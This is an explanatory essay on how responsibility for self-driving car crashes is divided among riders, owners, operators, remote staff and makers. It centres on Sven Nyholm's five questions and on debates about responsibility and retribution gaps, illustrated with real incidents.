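# Who is responsible for a self-driving car: those who switch it on, supervise it, understand it or monitor it

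## The people around a self-driving car and the senses of responsibility

In a self-driving car, computers do some or all of the driving. When a person drives, questions about a crash can start with the driver, who set the car going, watched the road, worked the brakes and knew roughly what the car would do. Automation splits that job among several people and companies, most of them nowhere near the car. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about which of them should answer for what the car does, and sometimes about whether anyone should.

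An ordinary robotaxi ride in Austin, Texas, involves many people. The ride-hailing company Uber offers rides there in cars that run the software of Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. If a customer requests an UberX and a Waymo car is free, the customer can confirm the match before the car sets out, according to Uber's *Your autonomous ride is arriving now*. The car arrives with no driver aboard and the customer's initials on its roof. The customer unlocks it by phone, sits anywhere but the driver's seat and starts the trip in the app.

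Uber matched the rider with the car. A contractor, Avomo, cleans, inspects, maintains and charges the cars, according to Fox Business's *Uber offering driverless rides in major Texas city*. Waymo kept the testing and operation of the driving system, along with roadside assistance (Waymo, 2024), so more than one company does the work of "the fleet operator". Waymo's engineers update the software. Its remote assistants answer questions that the software sends them from the road, and a more specialised team handles the aftermath of collisions and talks to emergency services, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Jaguar built the car. The rider doesn't own it. Uber calls the cars Waymo's fleet, though Waymo may not hold the title.

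It is not always obvious who switched the car on. The rider's tap starts a trip, but the driving system may already be running. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international edition of the engineering standard better known as SAE J3016, has a separate term, "dispatching entity", for whoever puts driverless cars into service. In one of its examples, the dispatcher checks that each car in a fleet is ready, engages its driving system, and disengages it when the car comes out of service, so one activation can cover a whole day of rides.

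Far fewer people are involved when the same customer uses a private car with driver assistance, meaning automation that steers and controls speed while a human supervises at all times. One person owns the car, picks the destination, switches the automation on, watches the road and can brake. The manufacturer still wrote the software and may update it. Brand names can obscure this difference. Tesla's system for private cars is called "Full Self-Driving" but still needs constant human supervision, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey noted in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

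### Who must watch and who must take over

J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). The details that matter most for responsibility are who has to watch the road while the automation runs and who takes over when it cannot continue.

At Levels 1 and 2 the driver does both. In a chart published in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE tells people using features at these levels that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

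At Level 3, the system does all the driving in the conditions its designers chose, such as a motorway traffic jam, and nobody has to supervise it. But someone must be ready to resume driving when the system issues a takeover request. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. If the human doesn't respond, the car may stop in its lane.

At Levels 4 and 5, the system has to bring the car to a safe state by itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder. Passengers have no part in this, and designers may stop them from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash. The Austin robotaxi is at Level 4 because it drives itself only in certain areas and conditions.

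The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on the next. It describes what designers expect people to do, even if they don't do it. Under ISO/SAE's definition, a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. SAE International (2021) meant the standard to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". A feature's level shows who was supposed to be watching, but not whether that person could reasonably have kept watching or deserves blame.

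### Watching, advising and driving from a distance

Supervising a car means watching it with the authority and the duty to correct or override it. The driver of a Level 2 car does this, and so does a safety driver, whom a company employs to sit in an automated car and step in when needed. Monitoring a car means only observing how it behaves, whether on the spot, remotely or through data from the whole fleet. Someone who monitors a car may have no way to intervene, as when an engineer reads last week's logs.

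In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises the software by answering a question or suggesting a path around an obstacle, while the software keeps driving. In early 2026 Senator Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff may do. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that the trucking company's remote staff may only give information and advice, and cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Remote assistants do not necessarily monitor the cars. Waymo's assistants do not follow any car continuously; they see one when its software sends a request, and the software can reject their advice. Remote staff at Zoox, another robotaxi company, do monitor the fleet, according to the company's reply, but they too can only advise.

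Remote driving is a different job, in which a distant human drives the car in real time and has the authority to overrule the automated system, according to the vocabulary published by BSI (2023), the British standards body. Tesla told the senator that, as a last resort, its remote staff may take control of a robotaxi that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph.

A remote driver can stop the car. A remote assistant can only answer, but an answer is sometimes enough to set the car moving.

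### Four things "responsible" can mean

That happened in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software prompted remote assistance to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

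Who was responsible? The word has at least four senses here, and they point in different directions.

- **Causal responsibility** means having helped to bring the event about. The agent's answer did that, and so did the software that acted on it.
- **The duties of a role** are what a job or position obliges someone to do. The agent's job was to answer correctly. Waymo's was to train the agent and to build software that rejects bad advice.
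- **Legal liability** is a duty to pay or to accept punishment, and it can exist without moral fault. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and this car had nobody in it. Waymo had already told the federal road safety regulator in December 2025, after earlier incidents with school buses, that it would recall 3,067 vehicles to update their software.
- **Moral blame** is what someone deserves for acting badly. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its account, so whether anyone deserved blame was open.

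Suppose the picture on the agent's screen was poor and the agent answered in good faith. The agent would then have helped cause the violation without deserving blame for it. A manager who knew about the poor pictures and did nothing might be to blame, while any penalty would probably go to the company. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. If each had an ordinary driver at the wheel, as seems likely, that driver would normally be responsible in all four senses.

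Companies use these distinctions. In February 2016 a Google test car hit a bus, and Google accepted "some responsibility". In May a man died when his Tesla, running on its Autopilot driver assistance, hit a truck. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible", but also promised better sensors. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017) interprets this as Tesla admitting that its product may have been part of the cause while denying legal, and perhaps moral, responsibility. He proposes five questions for finding the humans most responsible for what a car does.

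### Control and knowledge

Traditionally, a person can be blamed for an action only if they had control and knowledge. In *The responsibility gap*, the computer scientist and philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) writes that a responsible agent knows the particular facts surrounding the action, can freely form a decision, and can choose among suitable alternatives. Ignorance does not excuse a person who ought to have known better.

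Switching on a self-driving car bears on responsibility mainly as a form of control. The person who does it could have left the automation off, but they make that choice only once, and it gives them no say in how the car later handles a particular junction. How much people know when they make the choice varies widely. A dispatcher who has just checked the car is better informed than a rider who starts it from a phone.

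Supervision also involves control, which lasts as long as the drive but is only as good as the supervisor's knowledge. A supervisor who never sees the cyclist, or sees her half a second before impact, has a brake pedal but can do little to prevent the collision.

People who monitor a self-driving car learn particular facts, such as what it is doing now or what cars like it did last month. A company that has watched its cars misjudge several school buses can hardly claim that the next such mistake was unforeseeable. Monitoring gives people control only if they can act on what they see, by stopping the car or changing its software.

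Understanding provides more general knowledge. The understanding that matters is mostly macro-level, which means knowing what the system does, when it fails and what it needs from people, without knowing its inner workings. Someone with this understanding can foresee harm, so switching on a system they know performs badly in fog, on a foggy night, is a different act from switching it on in ignorance.

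In a private car with driver assistance, one person largely fills all four roles of switching on, supervising, understanding and monitoring the system, at least on paper. In a robotaxi, these roles are split among different people. The rider chooses to travel but knows little about the system and does not steer, while the engineers know the most about it but are not in the car to brake.

### The responsibility gap

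Some philosophers conclude that for certain machines, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. A responsibility gap is a harm that a machine causes but for which no one can fittingly be held responsible.

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The maker passes control to the operator by specifying in a manual what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the maker is responsible if it does not. In his example, a person who burns the house down with a normal candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

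Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias's example is a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker could not have predicted that, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, and the people running the building did not choose it. Matthias argues that nobody had enough control over what the lift did to take responsibility for it. Adding a human supervisor often won't help, since a supervisor cannot correct a machine that has better information or works too fast to follow. Matthias counts navigation computers in cars among the machines with better information.

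Part of this argument applies to a robotaxi. Matthias points out that engineers cannot read what a neural network has learned and can only test how it behaves, and testing cannot cover every street. But his strongest cases are machines that keep learning while they work. Waymo says that it validates its system in every software release cycle, which suggests much more control than the maker of that lift had. Matthias also makes a large concession where car companies are concerned, by allowing that a maker might be responsible for selling a machine without proper warning of its dangers, even if not for the particular thing it did.

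He also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the difference matters here. A legislature can make a company pay for every crash without settling who, if anyone, deserves blame.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow finds a similar gap in responsibility by ruling out each candidate in turn. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who should be tried for the war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. The more autonomous it is, the less they can predict or control what it does, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, much as an officer does when ordering artillery fire. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the order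 did not determine the attack, and punishing the officer risks injustice. The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but Sparrow argues that to punish something, one must be able to make it suffer in a way that people find morally compelling, and no foreseeable machine can suffer in that way.

Applied to self-driving cars, Sparrow's argument is that the maker cannot predict the car, the user cannot control it, and nobody can punish it. But Sparrow did not think that the "fire and forget" weapons of 2007 raised the problem. He had in mind future machines that act on something like their own desires and values, and it is doubtful that a car that takes a customer to the address she typed in is one of them.

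Sparrow's conclusion is also hard to apply to self-driving cars. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so it is unethical to use weapons that leave no one responsible. Road traffic has never met such a strict standard. People already accept that some crashes are nobody's fault and spread the cost through insurance, which Matthias describes as society's usual answer to blameless accidents. If nobody is responsible for a self-driving car's crash, a victim's family might receive compensation but have nobody to blame, and whether that is tolerable is a different question from the one Sparrow asks about war.

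## The philosophical argument for five questions about who is in charge

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) ask who should answer for accidents once cars drive themselves more safely than the average person does. They propose something close to insurance that pays for crashes without blaming anybody. Nyholm's five questions, in a paper published online in 2017 and in print in 2018, are largely a reply to them and to Sparrow. Nyholm's main claim is that some humans are almost always responsible for what a self-driving car does, so the hard problem is working out which of them are most responsible.

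### Why Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would share the cost

The maker is the obvious candidate. It sold the car, and if the software tends to fail in certain situations, the company probably knew or should have known. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would limit makers' liability because the cost of answering for every crash might stop companies from developing the cars at all. They estimate that even a 5 per cent cut in accidents would save hundreds of lives a year in a country like the United States, and they conclude that the state has a moral reason to set liability at a level companies can afford.

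The philosopher Patrick Lin raised a difficulty with counting lives in this way. Cars that halved 32,000 annual deaths might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that a safety measure is in a person's interest if it lowers that person's risk at the time of the decision, whatever happens later. A glued-in windscreen may occasionally delay a rescue, but fitting it was still in the victim's interest. They concede that this answer fails if the cars raise the risk for some identifiable group.

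Nyholm summarises them as arguing that makers should not be responsible, which is blunter than what they wrote. They want to limit makers' liability but keep enough of it to give companies a reason to improve their cars. They would also keep full liability for cases like the Ford Pinto, which they say Ford sold despite knowing of major safety defects, because fixing them seemed too expensive.

The user could answer for crashes instead. A law could require the person in the car to watch the road and step in when needed. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think such a duty is legitimate as long as it prevents accidents, but they doubt it will do so for long. German cars had about one injury accident for every 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. Someone sitting idle in a safer car would have to stay alert for a danger that arises perhaps once in two million kilometres, recognise it with little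 warning and react in time. If people typically can't do this, a state that blames a user for causing a death by inattention is telling the public something false about her, which they call defamation. They therefore favour the duty to intervene only as an interim arrangement.

Users might instead be held responsible for taking the risk of using a car at all. But every user takes much the same risk, and the one whose car kills a child differs from the others only in luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel holds that luck matters once a driver has done something wrong, so a speeding driver who hits a child deserves far more blame than one who meets nobody. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is wholly without fault, because everyone who drives knowingly endangers others. On Nagel's view, even the slightest fault would make bad luck, otherwise irrelevant, enormously important, which they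 find absurd. They conclude that all users of well-maintained self-driving cars should share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, which might depend partly on mileage. This responsibility would be financial, and nobody would face a criminal charge merely for riding in a car that crashed.

Nyholm doubts that a tax would satisfy people. He draws on the legal scholar John Danaher, who argues that after a robot harms someone, people will want to punish an individual but find no fitting target. Danaher calls this a retribution gap. The objection is rather weak, because wanting to punish someone doesn't make them deserve it, and punishing a user who could not have prevented the crash is what Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call defamation.

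Nyholm's other, more serious objection is to the argument, made by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin as well as Sparrow, that it is unfair to blame people for what a machine does because they lack control over it. He gives the example of a device that runs on a randomising algorithm. Someone who uses it knowing that it is dangerous and unpredictable is responsible for the harm it does. Unpredictability alone therefore can't produce a responsibility gap. The machine would also have to be an agent in its own right, in some serious sense.

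Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin could accept part of this, since they already hold users responsible for the risk. They could add that a car safer than a human driver is not much like a device its user knows to be dangerous. But the example shifts the argument to what kind of agent a self-driving car is, a question Nyholm thinks his opponents passed over.

### What kind of agent a car is

Nyholm sorts agents by what they can do and leaves aside whether they have intentions. He starts from cars that work as their makers intended, while much of the literature starts from accidents. He distinguishes four kinds of agency, each more demanding than the one before. Any of them may be limited to a particular domain, such as traffic.

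- Basic agency means pursuing a goal on the basis of representations of the world. A simple robot has it if it roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket.
- Principled agency means pursuing a goal within rules, as a footballer tries to score without handling the ball.
- Supervised and deferential agency means doing this under an authority who can stop the agent or take over, as a referee can stop a player.
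- Responsible agency means being able to understand criticism of one's conduct, and to defend that conduct or change it by appeal to principles.

A self-driving car has all of these kinds of agency except responsible agency. It heads for a destination using its sensors and an internal model of its surroundings, and follows the traffic rules. Its supervisor may be a person in the car who can take the wheel or an engineer who watches how the cars perform and changes their software. But the car cannot discuss its reasons or take responsibility for what it did. Nyholm compares it to a small child, who can follow a parent's rules but cannot yet argue about them, though the child can do far more things than the car.

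Supervised agency differs from the other kinds because it depends on other people, and not only on facts about the car, such as whether it follows traffic rules. The same car might therefore qualify one day and not the next, depending on who is watching. Nyholm also counts an engineer's monitoring as supervision, even though the engineer's next update can prevent only later collisions, not the current one. He needs this looser sense of supervision for his argument to cover cars in which nobody sits ready to drive.

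### From raking leaves to robbing a bank

A supervised agent can still act alone. Nyholm imagines a small child playing with toys while its parents watch. The child plays because it wants to, so this is individual agency. Then a parent tells the child to rake the leaves and watches to make sure the child does it the way the parent wants. Now the two are acting together, even if the child does nearly all the work, because the parent set the goal and manages how the child pursues it.

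A self-driving car is always in the position of the child with the rake, because it never decides for itself where to go. A passenger chooses to go to the grocery store, for example, while designers and lawmakers decide how safe the car should be and which rules it follows. Nyholm concludes that the car is a junior partner in a collaboration with humans, and that theories about individuals acting alone are unsuitable for allocating responsibility for what it does.

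Nyholm uses a bank robbery to show who is responsible for an unequal collaboration. An adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would start giving orders if necessary. The adult is clearly the one to hold responsible, because the adult started and managed the robbery and is the only fully responsible moral agent of the two. Nyholm makes a similar judgment about army officers who set a military robot's goals and will stop using it if it performs badly. He allows that a robot that appeared on the battlefield out of nowhere might leave a real responsibility gap, but armies do not get their robots that way.

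The robbery example is persuasive partly because one person has all the authority and wants the bank robbed. Nobody aboard a self-driving car wants to hit a truck. A closer comparison would be a parent who sends a child to rake leaves beside a road and looks away at the wrong moment. Blame would depend on how dangerous the road was and how long anyone could have kept watching. Blame would be even harder to assign if a neighbour had supplied the rake and promised to watch the traffic.

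### The two crashes of 2016

Nyholm models two of his cases on the crashes that open his paper. In one, a human travels in a car on autopilot, supervises the driving, and would take over or give new instructions if necessary. He argues that this human is the responsible party, as Tesla maintained after the fatal crash in Florida.

The actual crash fits the model less well. On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph, on a road with a 65 mph limit, and went underneath it, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. The car's collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The driver did not brake either. New Equipment Digest reported that he had his hands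 on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he spent on Autopilot. That doesn't prove he wasn't watching the road, but the NTSB concluded that he was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. He had a duty to supervise the car and the means to brake, but there is little sign that he was supervising.

The investigators said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention. They also found that Autopilot's design contributed, because it let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. According to Fortune (2017), the agency said Tesla could have done more to prevent such misuse.

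The NTSB does not assign blame, so its findings don't refute Nyholm's verdict. They do add a second candidate, but he could not have taken them into account because the agency adopted its report two months after his paper appeared. They also show a limit of his approach, since asking who was in charge of the Tesla will never identify the truck driver, who helped to cause the death.

In the other case, the designers and makers of a car monitor how it performs and regularly update it so that it drives as they think it should. Nyholm places the main responsibility on them. He models this case on the Google test car that hit a bus in Mountain View, California, on February 14, 2016. The car was preparing to turn right and had edged past a queue of stopped vehicles when it met sandbags and tried to get back into the lane. The test driver saw a bus coming in the mirror, assumed that it would yield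 and let the car continue, according to Government Technology. The car was moving at less than 2 mph and nobody was hurt. Google changed its software afterwards, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Takes Partial Blame After Self-Driving Car Hit Bus* (2016).

Google accepted some responsibility because there would have been no collision if its car hadn't moved, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Google at fault for its self-driving car crash?* That reason is about what caused the crash and has nothing to do with monitoring or updates. Google then said what its test driver had believed about the bus. By the reasoning of the Tesla case, the test driver should be responsible, as a human supervisor who could have stopped the car. The choice between driver and company matters less here because Google employed the driver. Both crashes involved a person in the seat and a company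 that promised to improve its cars, and Nyholm reaches different verdicts because he focuses on the person in the Tesla case and on the company's engineers in the Google case.

Nyholm considers a difficult case in which the person in the car simply bought it, while the company goes on monitoring and updating it. The traveller then sets the goal, he writes, the company determines how the car pursues it, and the car collaborates with both. This describes many private cars with driver assistance today fairly well. Nyholm does not say who is more responsible in such a case, but offers a set of questions to ask about it.

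### The five questions

In close to his own words, the questions are:

1. Under whose supervision and control is the car operating while it is in "autopilot" or "autonomous" mode?
2. Who is currently able to start the car, take it over or at least stop it?
3. Whose preferences about driving style is the car conforming to in that mode?
4. Who is in a better position to observe and monitor how the car actually behaves on the road?
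5. Who understands how the car functions, at least on a "macro-level"?

Nyholm adds that ownership, other rights and people's roles are relevant, because not every responsibility comes from direct control. He does not defend the questions individually, but his cases and the traditional conditions of control and knowledge suggest reasons for them.

Supervision matters because a supervisor has taken on the job of correcting the car. If she could have prevented a crash by doing that job, it is fair to hold her responsible for not doing it. Supervision matters much less when the car swerves without warning and leaves her no time to react. She is still the answer to the first question, but blaming her would be what Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call defamation.

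The ability to start, take over or stop a car gives a person alternatives, and people who had no alternative are hard to blame. In one court case, a judge declared that a driver named Packin was in full control of a car on cruise control. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* explains that the case seemed straightforward because Packin could switch the system on and set its speed, so his responsibility was in proportion to his control. The proportion is harder to judge when the car also steers itself, using software that engineers designed. Nyholm's question also combines several powers that a person can have separately. A robotaxi passenger can start a trip and perhaps end it, but can't take over the driving. Any pedestrian can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, but that ability doesn't make them responsible for what the car does next.

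The question about driving style follows from the idea of collaboration. If the car is somebody's junior partner, it matters whose wishes it carries out, and a person who picks a hurried style that follows other cars closely has accepted its risks. The answer can be split between the driver and the manufacturer. The driver in Florida had set Autopilot's speed at 74 mph, New Equipment Digest reported, but Tesla had decided how the car would look for obstacles.

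A related suggestion in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) is that giving people some choice of "ethics settings", within general limits, might make it easier to hold them responsible for bad outcomes. These settings would determine whom a car protects in an unavoidable crash. Lin calls free choice of settings a "terrible idea", because some people might choose on racist grounds.

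Sometimes, though, a preference has nothing to do with the harm. An owner may choose the gentlest setting, and the car may still fail to recognise a cyclist. Cars also follow lawmakers' preferences when they obey speed limits, but few people would blame the legislature for an ordinary collision at 30 mph.

Monitoring counts because people who observe a car can foresee what it will do. Nyholm asks who is in a better position to watch, whether or not they do, so a company with driving logs can't avoid responsibility by never opening them. It might avoid responsibility by never collecting them, which gives companies an awkward incentive not to gather data. More than one party can be well placed to watch, since the person in the seat sees this junction now and the company can see every junction its cars crossed last month. Some good observers are just bystanders. A shopkeeper who watches robotaxis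 mishandle the same corner every day may know more about it than anyone at the company, but has no power over the cars and no duty to manage them.

Understanding also makes harm foreseeable. Nyholm asks only for macro-level understanding, which ordinary users can have. But the person who understands a flaw best may be an outside researcher who has spent a year warning people about it. Ignorance does not always excuse someone either. A driver who understands little about the car because they never opened the manual may be more to blame for that reason.

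Ownership has similar exceptions. An owner decides who may use a car and whether to repair it, so an owner who lends out a car they know is faulty bears some responsibility. A bank that holds the title to a leased car formally has the same right but may know nothing about the car.

Roles help explain several of these cases. The shopkeeper and the researcher had no job that required them to act, but Google's test driver did. Many of the verdicts seem to depend on roles, though Nyholm gives them only a few sentences.

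### What Nyholm leaves open, and his later work

None of these counterexamples refutes the proposal, because Nyholm never claims that a single answer settles who is responsible. He presents the questions as ones people should discuss and says he has not settled how to divide responsibility among the humans involved.

That leaves no method for cases in which the five questions have different answers. For a privately owned car on driver assistance, supervision and the power to stop the car point to the driver, monitoring and understanding point mostly to the manufacturer, and driving style points to both. Adding up the answers would not help, because the paper does not imply that the questions matter equally, and because they overlap. Anyone who can supervise a car can presumably also stop it, so a tally would count the same power twice. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related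 to Robots and Automated Technologies* (de Jong, 2019) argues that finding the loci of responsibility does not settle how to divide it.

Nyholm also limits his questions to machines that humans control, or can at least turn off, and can alter when they dislike what the machines do. He grants that without those conditions real responsibility gaps may appear, and that philosophers would need a different framework for them. He thinks engineers should not build cars that fail these conditions, and that worries about uncontrollable machines should not shape judgments about the ones people can control. This is reasonable for a fleet that its operator can recall the same day. It is less clear what to say about a car that someone can stop in principle but not in time to prevent a crash, and much of Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument concerns such cars.

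Nyholm returns to the subject in his book *Humans and robots* (2020), in a chapter on human-robot collaborations and responsibility gaps. In a review of the book, *Sven Nyholm: Humans and Robots*, Sand (2020) reports that Nyholm keeps the comparison with parent and child and identifies where responsibility lies by asking, among other things, who has supervisory control, who switches the technology on, who understands it and who monitors it. Sand's list leaves out driving style, but Sand does not present it as complete.

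Nyholm also changed how he treats agency. In 2017 he worked out what kind of agent a car is and then drew conclusions about responsibility. According to Sand, in the book he treats whether robots are agents as a normative question, tied to how responsibility should be allocated, and doubts that it always has a clear answer. If so, agency can no longer serve as an independent premise, and the five questions need some other support. Sand asks what follows if the only acceptable interpretation of some robot is that it is not an agent.

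Morales (2023), in *A Review of Humans and Robots*, reads the book as treating robot agency as a distinct kind of agency, with different standards from human agency, and complains that Nyholm doesn't explain clearly how the two are related. Neither reviewer mentions a rule for weighing the answers against one another.

More recently, Nyholm (2025) asked in *The Future of Human Responsibility* whether AI creates gaps in praise as well as in blame. He argues that the two are not symmetrical, because people have different incentives in each case and the standards for deserving praise and blame differ. A carmaker, for instance, may be much more willing to take credit for the crashes its software avoids than to accept blame for the ones it causes.

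## Objections to the five questions and the rival tests

De Jong illustrates her objection to Nyholm with a car that one person can stop, another can update and a third is best placed to monitor, and that follows a fourth person's driving preferences. Asking Nyholm's five questions would identify all four people, but she concludes that identifying them does not close the responsibility gap.

### People who share a car but not a plan

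In Nyholm's bank robbery, the adult and the child have a single plan, and the adult is in charge. In his case of the privately owned car, the driver chooses to go to the grocery store and the company decides how the car gets there. De Jong sees two separate collaborations in this case, one between the driver and the car and one between the programmers and the car. The driver and the programmers have different goals and possibly conflicting interests, and they are not in one line of command. Nobody leads them all, so looking for the senior partner doesn't show who is responsible.

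She then supposes that the car crashes halfway to the store because it was in the wrong place at the wrong time. Perhaps neither the person who chose the destination nor the person who wrote the navigation software is to blame, since it isn't wrong to go shopping or to write software that picks an ordinary road. Helping to direct a car is not enough to make someone blameworthy for a crash, and a crash in which everyone behaved properly may just be an accident.

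Her argument is harder to answer when people made only small mistakes. Philosophers speak of a "problem of many hands" when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is unclear who is responsible for what. Suppose a camera supplier tests its product in rain but not in fog. A software team assumes the supplier covered fog, and a manager approves the release after reading reports from both. Each was a little careless, and none knew enough to foresee a collision in fog. According to de Jong, the hardware, algorithms and software of automated cars often come from networks of organisations with no clear hierarchy, so an outsider may never find out whose mistake mattered.

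### The wish to punish someone

If each person deserves only a little blame, victims may feel that nobody has answered for the harm. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher argues that as robots take over more activities, they will cause more of the harm, and people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But robots lack the mental states and the sensitivity to moral reasons that would make them deserve punishment, and their makers often won't deserve it either. Danaher calls this unmet wish to punish someone the retribution gap.

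This gap concerns punishment rather than compensation. Danaher thinks the law can arrange compensation fairly easily, such as through insurance funds or strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof that it was careless. In his account, a person deserves retributive punishment only for intending the harm, or for recklessness or gross negligence. Ordinary negligence is not enough, so a company might owe a victim a lot of money because of an engineer's ordinary mistake, even though the engineer doesn't deserve prison.

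Danaher gives two reasons why the makers of sophisticated robots will often escape this kind of blame. One is Matthias's point that makers cannot predict what a learning machine will do. The other is that large teams build such robots, so each member has little control over the result, and their shares of blame may not add up to anything as grave as the harm. De Jong notes that the argument does not require a robot that learns. She reads Danaher as saying that the problem already arises with a car that can brake, turn and accelerate in many settings without a human.

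His evidence that people want retribution comes from psychology and anthropology. In experiments by Carlsmith and Darley, for instance, people tended to punish in proportion to the wrong and to how blameworthy the wrongdoer was, even when they said they favoured deterrence. He also points to the financial crisis of 2008, after which many people wanted individual bankers punished and were not satisfied with fines for the banks. A fine for a car company might also fail to satisfy the family of someone its car killed.

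A believer in retribution could reply that nothing has gone wrong, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this, but worries about what happens if people still want someone punished. They may pick a scapegoat, or lose trust in the courts and take revenge themselves. He adds that opponents of retributive punishment might welcome the retribution gap as a chance to argue for something better.

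One way to close the gap would be to copy the military doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders answer for their troops' misdeeds. Senior managers would answer in the same way for the robots their companies release. Knowing this in advance would make the rule fairer to them and give them a reason to be careful. But Danaher has three doubts about this proposal.

- It may punish people who don't deserve it. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for war crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them. A more lenient rule would avoid such verdicts but might leave nobody to punish.
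- It may slow down the development of machines that save lives, including safer cars.
- It suits a large, well-integrated company much better than a scattered network of developers who have no boss.

De Jong uses the doubts about fairness and scattered organisations against Nyholm. This is slightly unfair, because Nyholm asks who actually supervises, monitors and understands the car, whereas command responsibility assigns blame to a position in advance, whatever its holder knew.

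### What Nyholm can answer

De Jong herself partly answers this objection. Nyholm never said that only one person could be to blame. She writes that if investigators found all the relevant people and gave each the right share of the blame, the shares might add up to the appropriate total. She accepts that his approach may be correct under ideal conditions but doubts that it would work in practice.

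Nyholm could also reply that not every dispute about blame is a responsibility gap. If four people can fittingly answer for a harm but disagree about their shares, there are too many candidates, which is a different problem from having none. Courts deal with it whenever several drivers cause a pile-up. Much of de Jong's argument concerns how hard it is to divide or trace responsibility, but responsibility can exist even when it is hard to trace.

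Blame also doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. If a mechanic skips a brake inspection and the car's owner then drives it drunk, the owner's drinking doesn't halve the mechanic's fault. Each is fully to blame for what they did, and a third careless person wouldn't reduce the blame on either. Compensation does have a fixed total, because the victim has one hospital bill that those responsible must divide. De Jong treats blame too much like compensation in worrying about whether small shares of blame reach the proper total.

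Danaher's point about scattered networks applies only weakly to robotaxis, at least as companies run them now, because a firm that operates a fleet has managers, contracts and the power to withdraw its cars. His point applies better when a hobbyist installs driving software that volunteers wrote.

But these replies don't help with the camera that nobody tested in fog. In that case each person's fault really is small, and the harm may be a death. Nyholm can identify the people involved and say that their employer should have made one of them responsible for testing in fog. But if the employer had no reason to expect the confusion, Nyholm may have to accept that nobody deserves blame in proportion to the death.

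### Partner or instrument

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, disputes an earlier step in Nyholm's argument, the claim that a person and a car act together. He grants that self-driving cars have supervised agency, and he agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in the model cases.

Two friends who go for a walk together are doing something that two strangers walking side by side are not. Philosophers generally explain the difference by saying that the friends share an intention, but they disagree about what that involves. For Margaret Gilbert, it involves commitments that the partners owe each other, which would exclude anything that cannot have obligations. John Searle treats shared intention as a basic biological phenomenon, which would exclude machines altogether. Köhler therefore tests Nyholm's claim against Michael Bratman's theory, which is more favourable to it. Applied to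 a drive home, Bratman's conditions are roughly these:

1. The person and the car each intend that the two of them drive home.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both intentions, and by means of individual plans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

A self-driving car can do its job without meeting even the first condition. It may intend to reach an address, in the thin sense that its software has a goal, while the passenger intends to use the car to get home. Neither has to intend that they drive home together. Köhler also considers the reply that Nyholm meant a hierarchy, with one partner in command. The version of Bratman's theory for hierarchies only changes how the partners fit their plans together, and they still need the shared intention. He allows that someone might one day build a machine that meets the conditions, but for most uses there would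 be no reason to.

Köhler argues instead that people use self-driving cars as instruments, much as they use police dogs. A dog is a simple agent and sometimes does things its handler didn't expect, yet nobody thinks this makes it mysterious who is responsible. The trainer must train the dog properly, make sure that a handler can control it, and tell buyers about the risks. The handler must know those risks, keep the dog away from bystanders and use it only for work it can do. Whoever neglects such a duty is responsible if harm results. Makers and users of AI have more control than trainers and handlers, so Köhler would hold them to stricter duties. He thinks the bank robbery fits this pattern too, because the adult uses the child as an instrument.

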